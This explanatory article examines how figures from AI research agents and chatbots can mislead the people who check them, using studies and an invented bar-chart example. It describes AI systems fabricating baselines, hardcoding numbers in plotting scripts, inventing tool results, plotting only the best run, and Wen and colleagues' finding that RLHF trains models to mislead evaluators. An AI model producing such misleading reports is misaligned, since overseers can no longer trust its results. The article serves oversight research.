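# How charts and figures can mislead people who check AI output

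## What a figure claims and who has to judge it

A figure is any chart, diagram, photograph or micrograph offered as evidence or explanation. AI systems now produce them routinely. A chatbot turns a spreadsheet into a line chart, a coding agent reports its test scores as bars, and a research agent delivers a whole paper with plots and captions. The overseer is the person who then has to accept, reject or grade the work. The overseer nearly always sees the figure, but the source data (the recorded measurements or raw images it should come from) often remain on the machine where the system ran.

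Misleading charts are much older than AI. Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Misinformed by Visualization*, trace the subject to the 1950s, when Darrell Huff collected examples from newspapers for his book *How to Lie with Statistics*. The main change with AI is that figures arrive quickly and look finished, and the overseer may be the first person to look at them.

### Research agents that draw their own evidence

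*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that takes a machine learning topic and returns a paper. It writes and runs the experiments, saves the measurements to files and plots them. A multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text) criticises the plots and checks the captions against them, and the system writes the manuscript around the result. The team picked three of these papers to submit to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which. One paper's review scores averaged 6.33, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The workshop was not very selective, accepting about 70% of submissions.

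In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave a newer Google system 107 problems from papers at top conferences. For 86 of them, the system improved on the published method and wrote up the work. The example paper they show has 9 figures and 12 tables, including those in the appendix. Each draft goes through a simulated peer review, and if the score is too low, the system runs more experiments and updates the text, tables and figures. No human intervenes between the problem statement and the finished paper.

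Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field, report that AI systems can produce a research paper for as little as $15, and that one system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They treat tables and figures as a separate stage of research, and the weakness they find there is that a figure can look professional and still have wrong labels or invalid numerical relationships.

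### Who does the judging

The person checking a figure is usually a user who asked for a chart and wants to know whether to act on it. Developers also recruit people to compare outputs. For instance, in *PaperOrchestra*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) had people compare machine-written papers side by side. Their system turns rough notes and an experiment log into a finished PDF with its own plots, diagrams, captions and tables. ScientistTwo uses it to write first drafts.

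For research, the overseer is usually a peer reviewer, and peer reviewers are short of time. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before. Graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of this reviewing, almost always unpaid. When one system writes all the papers, the overseer must first choose which ones to read. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes a dashboard design to help with that choice. Its case study is the FARS papers, most of which had middling review scores, so the scores alone gave little help in deciding which papers deserved a person's attention.

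Models also do a growing share of the judging. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, note that AAAI added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In their own experiments, AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a model reviewer can still be too lenient. Yamada and colleagues' Automated Reviewer agreed with past conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other, yet it accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for humans.

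Even a good reviewer can judge only the material it is given, and the Automated Reviewer is given the PDF. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer with only the manuscript could not tell if all of the paper's ablation studies (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes) were invented. Reviewers seem to be limited more by access than by ability. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the AI reviewers did have the code, and several experts singled out the code checks as something those reviewers did and the human reviewers had not. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) likewise reports that auditors find problems far more accurately with logs and code than with the final paper alone.

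Overseers often can't be given the data behind a figure because nobody has published it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that would let an outsider reproduce a run. They single out figures as a weak spot because a plot is where readers most directly inspect a claim, and a bad plot has "the visual authority of evidence while being unaudited". Most overseers currently get only an AI-written paper. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes giving reviewers a package that exposes the evidence instead.

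### How a bar chart carries a claim

The following example is invented and simple enough to try every later check on. An AI agent reports that its new method solves 148 of 200 tasks (74%), compared with 142 (71%) for the baseline, the existing method that the new one is meant to beat. The agent shows these results in a bar chart with two bars.

A plotting program turns each number into a length. If the vertical axis runs from $a$ to $b$ and the plot is $H$ centimetres tall, a value $v$ gets a bar of height

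$$h = H\,\frac{v-a}{b-a}.$$

On an axis from 0 to 100%, in a plot 10 centimetres tall, bars for 74% and 71% are 7.4 and 7.1 centimetres high. If the axis runs from $a$ to $b$ and the plot has height $H$, a bar of height $h$ represents the value $v = a + h(b-a)/H$. The reader has to look at the axis to find $a$ and $b$. A reader who compares just the bars gets the ratio of their heights, which equals the ratio of the numbers only when $a$ is zero. Readers also need the scale to recover numbers from charts that use position, such as scatter plots, or colour, such as heat maps.

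Readers rarely stop at the numbers. From 74% and 71%, they easily conclude that the new method is better, and then that they should switch to it. The chart shows only the two percentages, but the overseer will act on the conclusion. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) makes a related point about software checks on AI research, which is that a passing check certifies the artefact it examined but not the author's claim. For example, a plotting script that runs without errors provides very little evidence about which method is better.

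### Where an error can enter

Between the experiment and the overseer's conclusion lie several steps, and each can go wrong independently.

The agent first runs both methods on all 200 tasks and records 400 passes and failures. A faulty test script might record some failures as passes. Next, code reduces the 400 outcomes to a table of two percentages, and it might drop the tasks that timed out or count some twice. The drawing step can put a bar at the wrong height or use an odd axis. The caption can then describe a lead of six tasks as "substantially outperforms". Finally, the overseer might read the result in a hurry, or assume that higher is better when the axis shows error rates.

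In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) use a similar chain (curating the data, wrangling it into shape, visualising it, reading it) and show how the early steps can fail unnoticed. They plotted world energy use from a table of countries and years. The total across countries fell sharply in 2012, while the average rose sharply. Both charts were drawn correctly. The total fell because most countries had no record for 2012, and the average rose because the countries that remained were rich ones that use a lot of energy.

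Every summary also throws away information that no one can recover from the picture. McNutt and colleagues show one bar chart that fits four quite different datasets, including one where a single outlier produces the whole difference and one with hardly any data points. The bars in the invented chart would likewise be identical whether the new method solves everything the baseline solves plus six more tasks, or solves 40 tasks that the baseline fails and fails 34 that the baseline solves.

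In an automated pipeline, each step uses the previous step's output without checking it. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScientistOne* that an early mistake can make the final paper look more coherent, because every section repeats it. If an overseer sees 74% in the abstract, the table, the chart and the caption, all four may come from one line of code, so they don't count as four separate confirmations. *ScientistOne* requires each reported number to be traceable to a recorded output, such as an execution log.

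### Unsupported figures

An unsupported figure is a figure that leads a reasonable reader to a conclusion that its source data do not support. There are four ways for this to happen, and the invented bar chart can illustrate all of them:

- *Design distortion* is a choice of axis, scale, shape or colour that misrepresents correct numbers. The axis starts at 70%, and the new method's bar stands four times as tall as the baseline's.
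- *Mismatch* is a difference between what the figure draws or labels and the numbers in its source data. The results file has 74%, and the bar reaches 79%.
- *Omission* is leaving out runs, comparisons or uncertainty that would change the reader's conclusion. The agent ran the new method five times and plotted the best run.
- *Fabrication* is showing data or images that nobody ever recorded. The agent never ran the baseline, and 71% is a number that it made up.

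A single figure can fail in more than one of these ways. The energy charts also mislead by omission, because a note that most countries were missing from the 2012 data would have prevented both misreadings.

The definition excludes some bad figures. Lo and colleagues examined 6,500 images, found mostly by searching for terms like "misleading chart", and tagged 1,143 charts with at least one of 74 types of problem. Because of how they searched, we can't use these counts to estimate how common such problems are in general. Many of the tagged charts were merely useless, for instance because their axes had no titles or units. A chart that baffles readers doesn't lead them to a false conclusion. Neither does a visibly broken plot, because readers can see that something is wrong.

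The definition also excludes charts that accurately show bad measurements. If the test script recorded failures as passes, the chart may match its source data perfectly and still be wrong about the world. McNutt and colleagues use a wider term, "visualization mirage", for any chart whose apparent message proves unsupported on a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis. The advantage of the narrower definition is that an overseer can apply it by checking the figure against its records, but a figure can pass this check even if the experiment is worthless.

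How much information the overseer needs to catch a problem depends on the kind of problem. A cut axis is visible in the figure. A bar at 79% looks normal until someone opens the results file. The four unreported runs appear only in the logs, if the system kept them, and an invented baseline looks exactly like a real one. Lo and colleagues similarly say that manipulated data in charts are impossible to identify from the image without knowing the context.

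### Why intent is left out

None of the four kinds requires anyone to mean harm. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) attributes many misleading charts to unintentional design errors and others to people spreading disinformation. Lo and colleagues avoid the question of intent by using only the word "issues", and they describe designers who did their best with awkward material, such as survey data with uneven age groups or a round Earth on a flat map.

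Even fabrication can happen without a plan to deceive. Ding and colleagues describe a failure in which a model that should call an external tool instead makes up a plausible result and continues as if the tool had returned it. It is hard to say whether this counts as lying, but much easier to tell whether the number came from a measurement.

US law on scientific misconduct takes intent into account. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2020) defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them, and its definition of falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. These definitions cover much of the same ground as fabrication, mismatch and omission. But under the current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the same code, a finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally,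 knowingly or recklessly. That requirement makes sense for deciding whether to punish a scientist, but it is hard for an overseer to apply to a bar chart. The axis that starts at 70% might be a default of the plotting software, a habit the model picked up from published papers, or a deliberate attempt to impress, and the chart looks the same in each case. An overseer deciding how far to trust the agent next time has good reason to find out which it was, and will have to check the code and logs to do so.

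## Whether figures mislead more than prose

An AI agent usually reports a result twice, once in a chart and once in a sentence. If people accept more false claims from charts than from sentences, an overseer with limited time should spend most of it checking the charts. Charts might mislead people more than sentences do, but most of the relevant experiments did not test that.

### What the experiments compare

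Three comparisons are easy to confuse:

- A distorted chart against an honest chart of the same data. This measures how much harm a bad axis or shape does. Without a prose version, it can't show whether prose would have done better.
- A true chart against true text. This measures which format informs or persuades people better when the claim is correct.
- A false chart against false text. This measures whether people accept more false claims when a figure carries them, which is what the overseer needs to know.

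Results for true claims may not hold for false ones. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that an evaluator accepts as true. Discernment is the share of true claims accepted minus the false acceptance rate. Suppose people reading prose accept 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so their discernment is 30 percentage points, and charts raise acceptance of true claims to 80%. If charts do this by looking scientific, they may also raise acceptance of false claims to 50%, leaving discernment at 30 points. If they do it by making the data easier to understand, acceptance of false claims may fall to 30%, raising discernment to 50 points. An experiment with only true claims would show the same increase, from 70% to 80%, in both cases.

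### True charts against true text

The strongest result in favour of charts comes from political science. *The roles of information deficits and identity threat* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2017) describes a 2011 experiment with 359 people, nearly all of them Republicans. Some participants saw a line chart of temperatures since 1940, adapted from a NASA press release. Others read a paragraph based on the same release, and a control group got neither. All of them then said whether they thought average global surface temperatures had gone up, stayed about the same or gone down over the previous thirty years.

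Answers went on a scale from 1 (gone up a lot) to 5 (gone down a lot), so a lower score is more accurate. The control group averaged 2.38, the people who read the paragraph 2.27, and the people who saw the chart 1.71. Among strong Republicans, an estimated 35% of the control group wrongly answered that temperatures had fallen or stayed the same, compared with 12% of those who saw the chart. Among other Republicans the figures were 49% and 10%. The paragraph had no measurable effect. (Nyhan and Reifler also tested a self-affirmation exercise, and these numbers leave out the people who did it.)

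The paragraph didn't give the answer until its third sentence, after listing four scientific institutions, so a blunter paragraph might have done better. But people spent about as long on the paragraph as on the chart, so they probably didn't skip it. Although the chart conveyed the data better, Nyhan and Reifler found no measurable difference between chart and text on the broader question of whether people concluded that global warming is a proven fact.

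Later work found a smaller effect. In 2020, Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda, in *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative*, gave 160 people an interactive presentation about the opioid epidemic in the United States. Half of them saw the data as bar charts. The other half got the same numbers in the prose, next to identical arguments. A survey of 16 questions, before and after, measured how far people moved towards the presentation's point of view. Those who saw charts moved further, by 0.31 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.63. In raw terms they moved 6.1 points and the text group about 4.3, when the largest possible move was 64. (The paper prints 3.05 for the text group, but that is also the bottom of the group's confidence interval and looks like a misprint. The other averages imply 4.3.)

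In *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*, Fratamico (2014) summarises an older experiment by Pandey and colleagues, who showed 720 people arguments about video games, corporate tax or prison, with the supporting numbers in either charts or tables. Charts were about 8% more persuasive for people without strong views on the topic. One argument was that violent video games don't contribute to youth violence, partly because game sales quadrupled between 1995 and 2008 while juvenile crime fell. The numbers came from real sources, but two trends moving in opposite directions are weak evidence about cause. The experiment may therefore have partly measured how much charts help a weak inference persuade people. That is closer to the overseer's problem than the temperature question is, although the experiment compared charts with tables rather than with prose.

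Charts may also help people remember data. Ciccione, Caroti and colleagues (2025), in *The superiority of graphics over text in long-term memory retention*, gave 92 psychology students four short topics with five or six data points each. After a two-hour class on something else, the students took a surprise test. Those who had seen charts got the main pattern wrong 6% of the time, compared with 21% for tables and 27% for text, even though the text had stated the correct answer word for word. When a separate group of 80 students answered immediately, the gap between charts (9.4% errors) and text (14.7%) could have been due to chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a real difference.

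Some students in the two-hour experiment saw charts with a vertical scale that exaggerated or flattened the trend, and they got 39% of the answers wrong, compared with 27% for text. All of the text was true (none of it, for example, described a flat trend as a rise), so the experiment can't show which format does more harm when the claim is false. The results do suggest a risk for a reviewer who looks at a chart in the morning and writes the report in the afternoon, because the trend may be what they remember.

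Comparisons like these are also easy to confound. A 2017 PLOS discussion of infographics for health evidence agrees with researchers who call the findings "mixed". In one comparison it covers, the infographic contained detailed information that the plain text lacked, so the two versions differed in content as well as format.

### The drug chart and its replication

In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University made the bolder claim that a chart persuades people even when it adds no information. In their first experiment, according to The Journalist's Resource, 61 people recruited online read about a medication that supposedly reduced the chance of catching a cold, and half of them also saw a bar chart. The chart only repeated the text's figures for how many people had the illness, which were 87% of the control group and 47% of those who took the drug. Legally Sociable's *Adding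 a chart to scientific findings makes it more persuasive* (2014) quotes the results from the New York Times: 68% of the people who only read the text believed that the drug worked, compared with 97% of those who also saw the chart. Each group had about 30 people, so the difference amounts to eight or nine of them.

Tal and Wansink then tested whether the chart worked only because it repeated the message. In a second experiment, with 56 people, the text-only group read an extra sentence that repeated some of the information. WRVO (2014) reported that the people who saw the chart still rated the drug as more effective. In a third experiment, with 57 people, those who saw a drug's chemical formula expected it to work for two hours longer. Tal and Wansink concluded that charts and formulas persuade because people associate them with science. If so, an AI agent could make any claim, true or false,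 more believable by plotting it.

A more innocent explanation is that the chart helped people see how well the drug worked, in which case it would be reasonable for them to believe in it more. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tested this by repeating the experiment four times on two crowdsourcing platforms, with 623 people in total. They measured how effective people thought the drug was and how well they understood the numbers. The text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably by very little.

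The failure to replicate doesn't seem to depend on the choice of statistical analysis. Kay and Dragicevic, in *A Multiverse Reanalysis of Likert-Type Responses*, analysed the same effectiveness ratings in nine ways. All nine analyses found no difference in three of the four experiments, and in the fourth all nine found that the text alone was more persuasive. Because the reanalysis used the same data, it isn't a second replication. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one attempt, by Dragicevic and Jansen, with the outcome "failed".

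Dragicevic and Jansen had ten times as many people as the original chart experiment, so the 97% figure deserves little weight. Their result is still compatible with the other experiments. The drug text contained two numbers, and a reader can take in 87% and 47% from a sentence. Seventy years of temperatures are much harder to put into words. So charts might persuade more than text mainly when the data have a shape that prose conveys badly, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. If so, a chart with two bars (74% and 71%, say) would add little for an overseer who has read the same scores in a sentence, while a plot of a model's error falling over thousands of training steps could add a lot.

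### Polish and credibility

The look of a chart also affects how much people believe it. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues asked 148 people to rate the credibility of bar charts' messages from 1 to 7. Each decorated chart had a plain twin with the same data. Plain charts averaged 5.04 and decorated ones 4.34. Among the decorated charts, cartoon versions with hand-drawn lines and lettering averaged 3.76, while those that used realistic pictures as bars averaged 4.88. People's scores on a short chart-reading test were not significantly related to their ratings.

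In a second experiment, 160 people ranked six versions of the same chart. Colour raised credibility compared with grey, while hand-drawn lettering and cartoon bars lowered it. Realistic picture bars raised credibility according to the abstract, but lowered it according to a summary figure in the same paper.

An AI agent doesn't need special polish to make a chart look credible, because a plotting program produces roughly the style that participants trusted most, with plain coloured bars and an ordinary typeface. Some participants, however, trusted a decorated chart because it looked like more work. One said of a picture chart that "someone was paid to make this aesthetically pleasing". Apparent effort may once have been a sensible reason to trust a chart, but it is a poor one now that a model can restyle a chart in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the numbers.

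People who make charts with AI also seem to judge them by how they look. In interviews for *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who used ChatGPT to make charts, eight participants said they trusted their charts because the charts seemed clear. Some of those charts had design flaws that the participants hadn't noticed. One participant called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", though that person's charts averaged 2.4 flaws. The researchers identified only three attempts to verify the data, mostly questions about the method of calculation. Participants usually reacted only after something seemed to go wrong. ChatGPT recognised a problem in only 8 of 32 ambiguous or otherwise problematic requests, so participants couldn't count on it to warn them.

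The study didn't test a prose version, and the same people might have accepted a clearly written summary just as readily. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) has a similar limitation. It tested LinkQ, a tool that uses a language model to query a database of linked facts. Users often trusted the tool's sensible-looking diagrams and written explanations even when the results were wrong. Because the diagrams and explanations appeared together, it's impossible to tell which of them led users to trust the results.

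### False images against false text

*Beyond textual disinformation*, by Hameleers and van der Meer, comes closest to testing false figures against false text. In December 2023, they showed mocked-up news articles to 982 American adults. One article falsely claimed that a missile had struck MH370, the Malaysian airliner that vanished in 2014. Another reported an invented peace deal between the Russian and Ukrainian presidents. Participants saw the false claims as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with real video taken out of context.

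The pictures were not generally more credible than the text. For the airliner story, format made no difference to credibility. For the Ukraine story, people found the video more credible than the text, while the AI image had at most a marginal advantage. The video was genuine footage with a false story attached. Fact-checks reduced credibility by about the same amount in every format.

The quality of an image may matter more than its presence. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), Guo, Zhong and Hu showed 212 people 20 false headlines with AI images and 20 true headlines with real photographs. People believed a false headline more when they found its image realistic and thought it provided strong evidence. This is a correlation, and people who already believe a headline may well judge its image more generously. The study also had no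 group that read the headlines without images.

The same researchers found a hint that paying attention to the images helps. The 212 people had rated every image and its value as evidence before they rated their belief in the headlines, while a new group of 150 went straight to the belief ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in false headlines averaged 4.14 among those who had examined the images first and 4.41 among those who had not. Belief in true headlines was about the same in both groups (4.81 and 4.78). The effect is small, but it reflects better discernment rather than a general rise in scepticism.

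These results may not transfer well to charts in AI reports. Realism matters for photographs because they look like direct records of events, but a bar chart can't be realistic in that sense. News readers also bring opinions and background knowledge, whereas an overseer usually has no independent idea whether an agent solved 142 tasks or 148. The news stories were untrue, but a misleading chart may contain only correct numbers. An overseer also has to make a decision and can often ask for the data, while someone rating a headline in a survey has little reason to ask. The results probably transfer better to micrographs and other scientific photographs. For charts, they are mainly a reason to doubt that visual evidence always beats text.

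### Prose can also become more convincing

Anyone who argues that figures are the greater danger also has to account for how misleading AI prose can be. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so a wrong answer can earn a high rating if it seems right. The researchers hired skilled evaluators to judge a model's outputs from before and after this training, using reading questions and programming tasks whose correct answers could be checked automatically. They found that the training made wrong answers more convincing.

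The researchers' main measure was how often evaluators approved a wrong answer, which is the false acceptance rate. They calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, because if the two versions had failed on different questions, one set of errors might have been harder to spot. The 2024 models are long out of date, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. But the mechanism isn't specific to prose. If people rate reports that contain charts, the same kind of training could reward charts that look right.

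More recent work on prose provides a useful template for testing figures. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judge whether AI answers are correct with the help of a model's explanation, retrieved passages or the full source text. The researchers plant wrong answers among the right ones, so they know which answers people should reject. They measure trust with a questionnaire, and separately measure reliance by how often people accept the answers. The two can differ, because someone may say they distrust AI and still accept nearly every answer.

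### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge the same AI claims, some of them false, in matched figures and prose. Such an experiment would not be very hard to run. The researchers would collect results from AI-run experiments for which they have the source data, and write a true and a false claim about each result. They would then make two versions of every claim, one as a sentence and one as a chart. Each participant would see a random mixture of true and false claims, never the same result twice, and accept or reject each one. The researchers would then compare the false acceptance rate and discernment between the two formats.

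The hard part of comparing figures with prose is making the two versions match. For a mismatch, the chart and the sentence both give the score as 79% when the results file has 74%. For fabrication, both include the same invented baseline, and for omission, both report only the best of five runs. Design distortion is harder to match because a sentence has no axis to truncate. A phrase like "substantially outperforms" is probably the closest equivalent of a chart that makes a three-point lead look enormous, but researchers could disagree about whether the two exaggerate equally, so it would be best to analyse those items separately.

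Such an experiment also needs to be larger than many of those above. Suppose that the true false acceptance rate is $p_1 = 40\%$ for prose and $p_2 = 50\%$ for figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 385$$

independent judgements of false claims. By the same formula, an experiment with 30 judgements per arm, about the size of Tal and Wansink's first one, could reliably detect only a difference of around 35 points.

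Measuring discernment takes more data, because it also depends on the answers to true claims. If people accept 80% of true claims in both formats, detecting a 10-point difference in discernment requires about 636 judgements of true claims and 636 of false claims in each arm.

These numbers are right only if the judgements are independent, and judgements by the same person aren't, because some people accept almost everything. If each person judges $m$ false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's answers, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten false claims each and a correlation of 0.1, the 385 judgements become about 730, or 73 people per arm. The experiment also needs many different claims, since a result from five charts might not hold for others.

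Another group should get the chart and the sentence together, because agents usually report their results that way. Having both might make a false claim more convincing, or it might help people notice when the two disagree. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on combining text with charts, cites a study in which linking the text of data-driven articles to their charts helped people detect misinformation. The linking also made the articles seem more credible, so the proposed experiment would have to include true claims as well as false ones to test whether people judge claims better with both or just accept more of them.

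## Finding out how a figure was made

An overseer judging a figure should first find out how the system made it. Measuring the bars is one of the most useful checks if an image model drew them, because image models can easily draw a bar at the wrong height. It is usually a waste of time if the figure came from a plotting program, which almost never makes that mistake.

There are three common routes:

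- A *code-rendered figure* is a figure that a plotting program draws from a table of numbers. The AI model only writes the code.
- An *image-generated figure* is a figure whose pixels an image model produces directly, with no plotting step.
- *Refinement* means having a model restyle or edit a figure that already exists.

A figure can be made with more than one method. For example, an agent might plot its results with code and then have an image model make the chart prettier. The overseer should treat that chart as image-generated, because the image model could have changed the bars after the code drew them.

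### Code-rendered figures

In the invented comparison of a new method (74%) with a baseline (71%), the test results are in a file with 400 rows, one for each method on each task. The model writes a short script that loads the file, calculates the two percentages and passes them to a plotting library such as Matplotlib, which draws the bars and saves the picture.

Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Charts Are Not Images*, write this process as

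$$I = R(\sigma), \qquad \sigma = (C, S),$$

where $I$ is the image, $R$ is the plotting program and $\sigma$ is the specification that it receives. The content $C$ consists of the data, the chart type and the rule that assigns data to shapes. The style $S$ covers colours, fonts, spacing and the like. $R$ is deterministic, so the same specification always gives the same image. An overseer who trusts the plotting program can therefore look for errors in the specification and the data. Kong and colleagues call ordinary result plots the most tractable kind of scientific figure for this reason: a system can draw them from structured data, and running the code tests them.

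This only works if the script really uses the data. Here is a script that does:

```
results = pd.read_csv("results.csv")
scores = 100 * results.groupby("method")["passed"].mean()
plt.bar(scores.index, scores)
```

And here is one that doesn't:

```
plt.bar(["baseline", "new method"], [71, 74])
```

The two scripts draw the same bars, but in the shorter one the model wrote the numbers directly into the code. If the model had got them wrong or made them up, Matplotlib would have plotted them just as neatly.

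A script that reads the right file can still produce a misleading chart. It might drop the tasks that timed out, or start the axis at 70%. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with 12 people in which accuracy was 71.2% on correct charts and 51% on misleading charts made by models. Elsewhere, the paper gives the drop as 13.3 points, which doesn't match those numbers. Knowing that code drew a figure mostly rules out a mismatch between the bars and the table, but design distortion, omission and fabrication remain possible.

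### Image-generated figures

An image model generates a picture from a prompt. Even if the prompt contains the whole table of results, no step converts a value such as 74% into a bar length. The bar, its label and the axis marks are only parts of a picture that looks like a chart. The label can therefore read 74% while the bar reaches 79% on the axis, and the picture can include an extra bar that nobody requested.

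*When AI Lies with Charts* (2026) describes 100 infographics on 20 themes made by Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model. A human expert and an AI model annotated them using Lo and colleagues' taxonomy of chart errors, and found at least one misleading element in 99. The recurring problems were invented data, inconsistent encodings (for example, bars whose lengths don't follow one scale), unsuitable chart types, incomplete charts and misleading framing. Visual design errors were as common as in Lo and colleagues' collection of flawed charts. Problems with the origin of the data and contradictions within a chart stood out even more.

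The 99% figure needs careful reading because it counts any infographic with at least one flaw, and some of the flaws in the taxonomy are minor. More importantly, a model is likely to invent numbers when a prompt names a topic and supplies none. To the extent that prompts are like that, a study of this kind partly measures what models do without data, whereas an overseer usually wants to know what happens when the data exist and the model has them.

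Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IGenBench*, tested that case. They took 600 real infographics, extracted the design and the data from each, corrected the extraction by hand, and put both into a prompt. Ten image models then drew the infographics. A multimodal model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the results with 5,259 yes/no questions, such as whether every item appeared and whether the sizes of the shapes matched the numbers. Anything ambiguous counted as wrong. (*DEEPCHART* (2026), a benchmark of data-science charts, uses the same kind of strict yes/no question.)

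Nano Banana Pro was by far the best of the ten, with 90% of the answers correct, but only 49% of its infographics were correct on every question. The gap is mostly due to the number of questions, about 8.8 per infographic. If errors fell at random, $0.9^{8.8}$, or about 40%, of the infographics would have been entirely correct. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 got 55% of the answers right and 12% of the infographics entirely right.

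Gemini's average scores correlated closely with those of human experts (0.90). But each average covered a batch of 25, so the correlation doesn't show that Gemini was reliable on any single question.

Errors were more common in the data than in the titles. Nano Banana Pro got 98% of the questions about titles right, but 86% of those about whether sizes and other visual properties matched the numbers, and 84% of those about whether all the data were there. In one example, the model was told to draw 15 bubbles showing the world's most visited websites, but it drew 16, some in the wrong colour.

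Newer image models still draw some types of chart less accurately than others. *ArtChart* (2026) compares nine methods, including ones that use GPT-Image-2, on 200 charts. The average score for mathematical accuracy was 7.71 for bar charts, 5.72 for pie charts and 5.13 for area charts. Layout was also worse in pie charts, where labels ended up attached to the wrong slices. An overseer with only a few minutes to check an image-generated report should probably start with the pie and area charts.

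### Why looking at the figure is not enough

Garbled text used to reveal that a figure was image-generated, and it sometimes still does. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a benchmark of natural-science illustrations, identifies text and scientific reasoning as the main bottlenecks for current models. In a small pilot, Chen (2026) found in *Can AI Draw Science?* that text was the weakest point of all three systems. A misspelt protein name at least gives readers a reason to distrust the figure. Nano Banana Pro's results suggest that these visible errors are disappearing faster than the less obvious ones, because a chart can now have a perfect title and a bar of the wrong height.

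People also miss small defects. In a study for *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), ten computer science undergraduates judged model-made charts. When they had to accept or reject a chart, their agreement with the benchmark was 96% for reproducing a chart and 89% for editing one. When they compared two charts, agreement fell to 65% on visual style and 67% on colour consistency. The researchers attributed this to tired non-experts accepting charts with subtle flaws they had overlooked.

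The file format is at best a hint about how a figure was made. Image models typically produce pixel images, whereas plotting programs can save either pixel images or vector graphics, in which every bar is a separate shape with exact coordinates. But some tools now recover the text and shapes from a generated picture and turn them into an editable slide, so a bar that the overseer can click on and drag may have no connection to a table of data.

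### PaperBanana and the cost of polish

Besides charts of results, research agents draw method diagrams, which use boxes and arrows to show how a system works. Most machine learning papers have one. *PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, January 2026) presents a system for drawing these diagrams, and its tests show quite precisely what a figure can lose when it is polished.

PaperBanana has five agents, each of them a model with its own job:

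1. The Retriever picks similar diagrams from a collection of published ones.
2. The Planner reads the paper's method section and the caption, and writes a detailed description of the diagram.
3. The Stylist rewrites the description to follow a style guide, which it has compiled from the whole collection.
4. The Visualizer, an image model, draws the diagram.
5. The Critic compares the drawing with the paper's text and corrects the description, and the Visualizer draws it again. This happens three times.

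The test set was 292 method diagrams from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. A model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compared each generated diagram with the one that the paper's human authors had drawn. A win scored 100, a tie 50 and a loss 0, so human diagrams score 50 by definition. Zhu and colleagues then switched agents on and off:

| Version | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Aesthetics | Overall |
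|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Stylist, no Critic | 39.2 | 61.7 | 67.4 | 49.2 |
| Stylist, no Critic | 30.7 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 45.6 |
| Stylist, one round of criticism | 38.3 | 75.2 | 68.9 | 51.8 |
| Stylist, three rounds of criticism | 45.8 | 80.7 | 72.1 | 60.2 |

Adding the Stylist raised conciseness by 17.5 points and aesthetics by 4.7, but lowered faithfulness by 8.5. Zhu and colleagues explain that polishing sometimes left out technical details, and these omissions are partly why the diagrams got cleaner.

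One round of criticism recovered 7.6 of the 8.5 points, and three rounds raised faithfulness above where it had started. But this doesn't show that polishing a diagram no longer reduces its faithfulness once there is a critic, because the ablation doesn't include a version with three rounds of criticism and no Stylist.

The complete PaperBanana system scored 60.2 overall, which beats the human diagrams, but its faithfulness score of 45.8 does not. The overall score depends first on faithfulness and readability, and if those don't produce a winner, conciseness and aesthetics decide. A diagram that is less faithful than the human one but easier to read therefore goes to the tiebreak, where PaperBanana is very strong. An overseer who hears that a system "outperforms humans" at drawing figures should ask for the separate faithfulness score.

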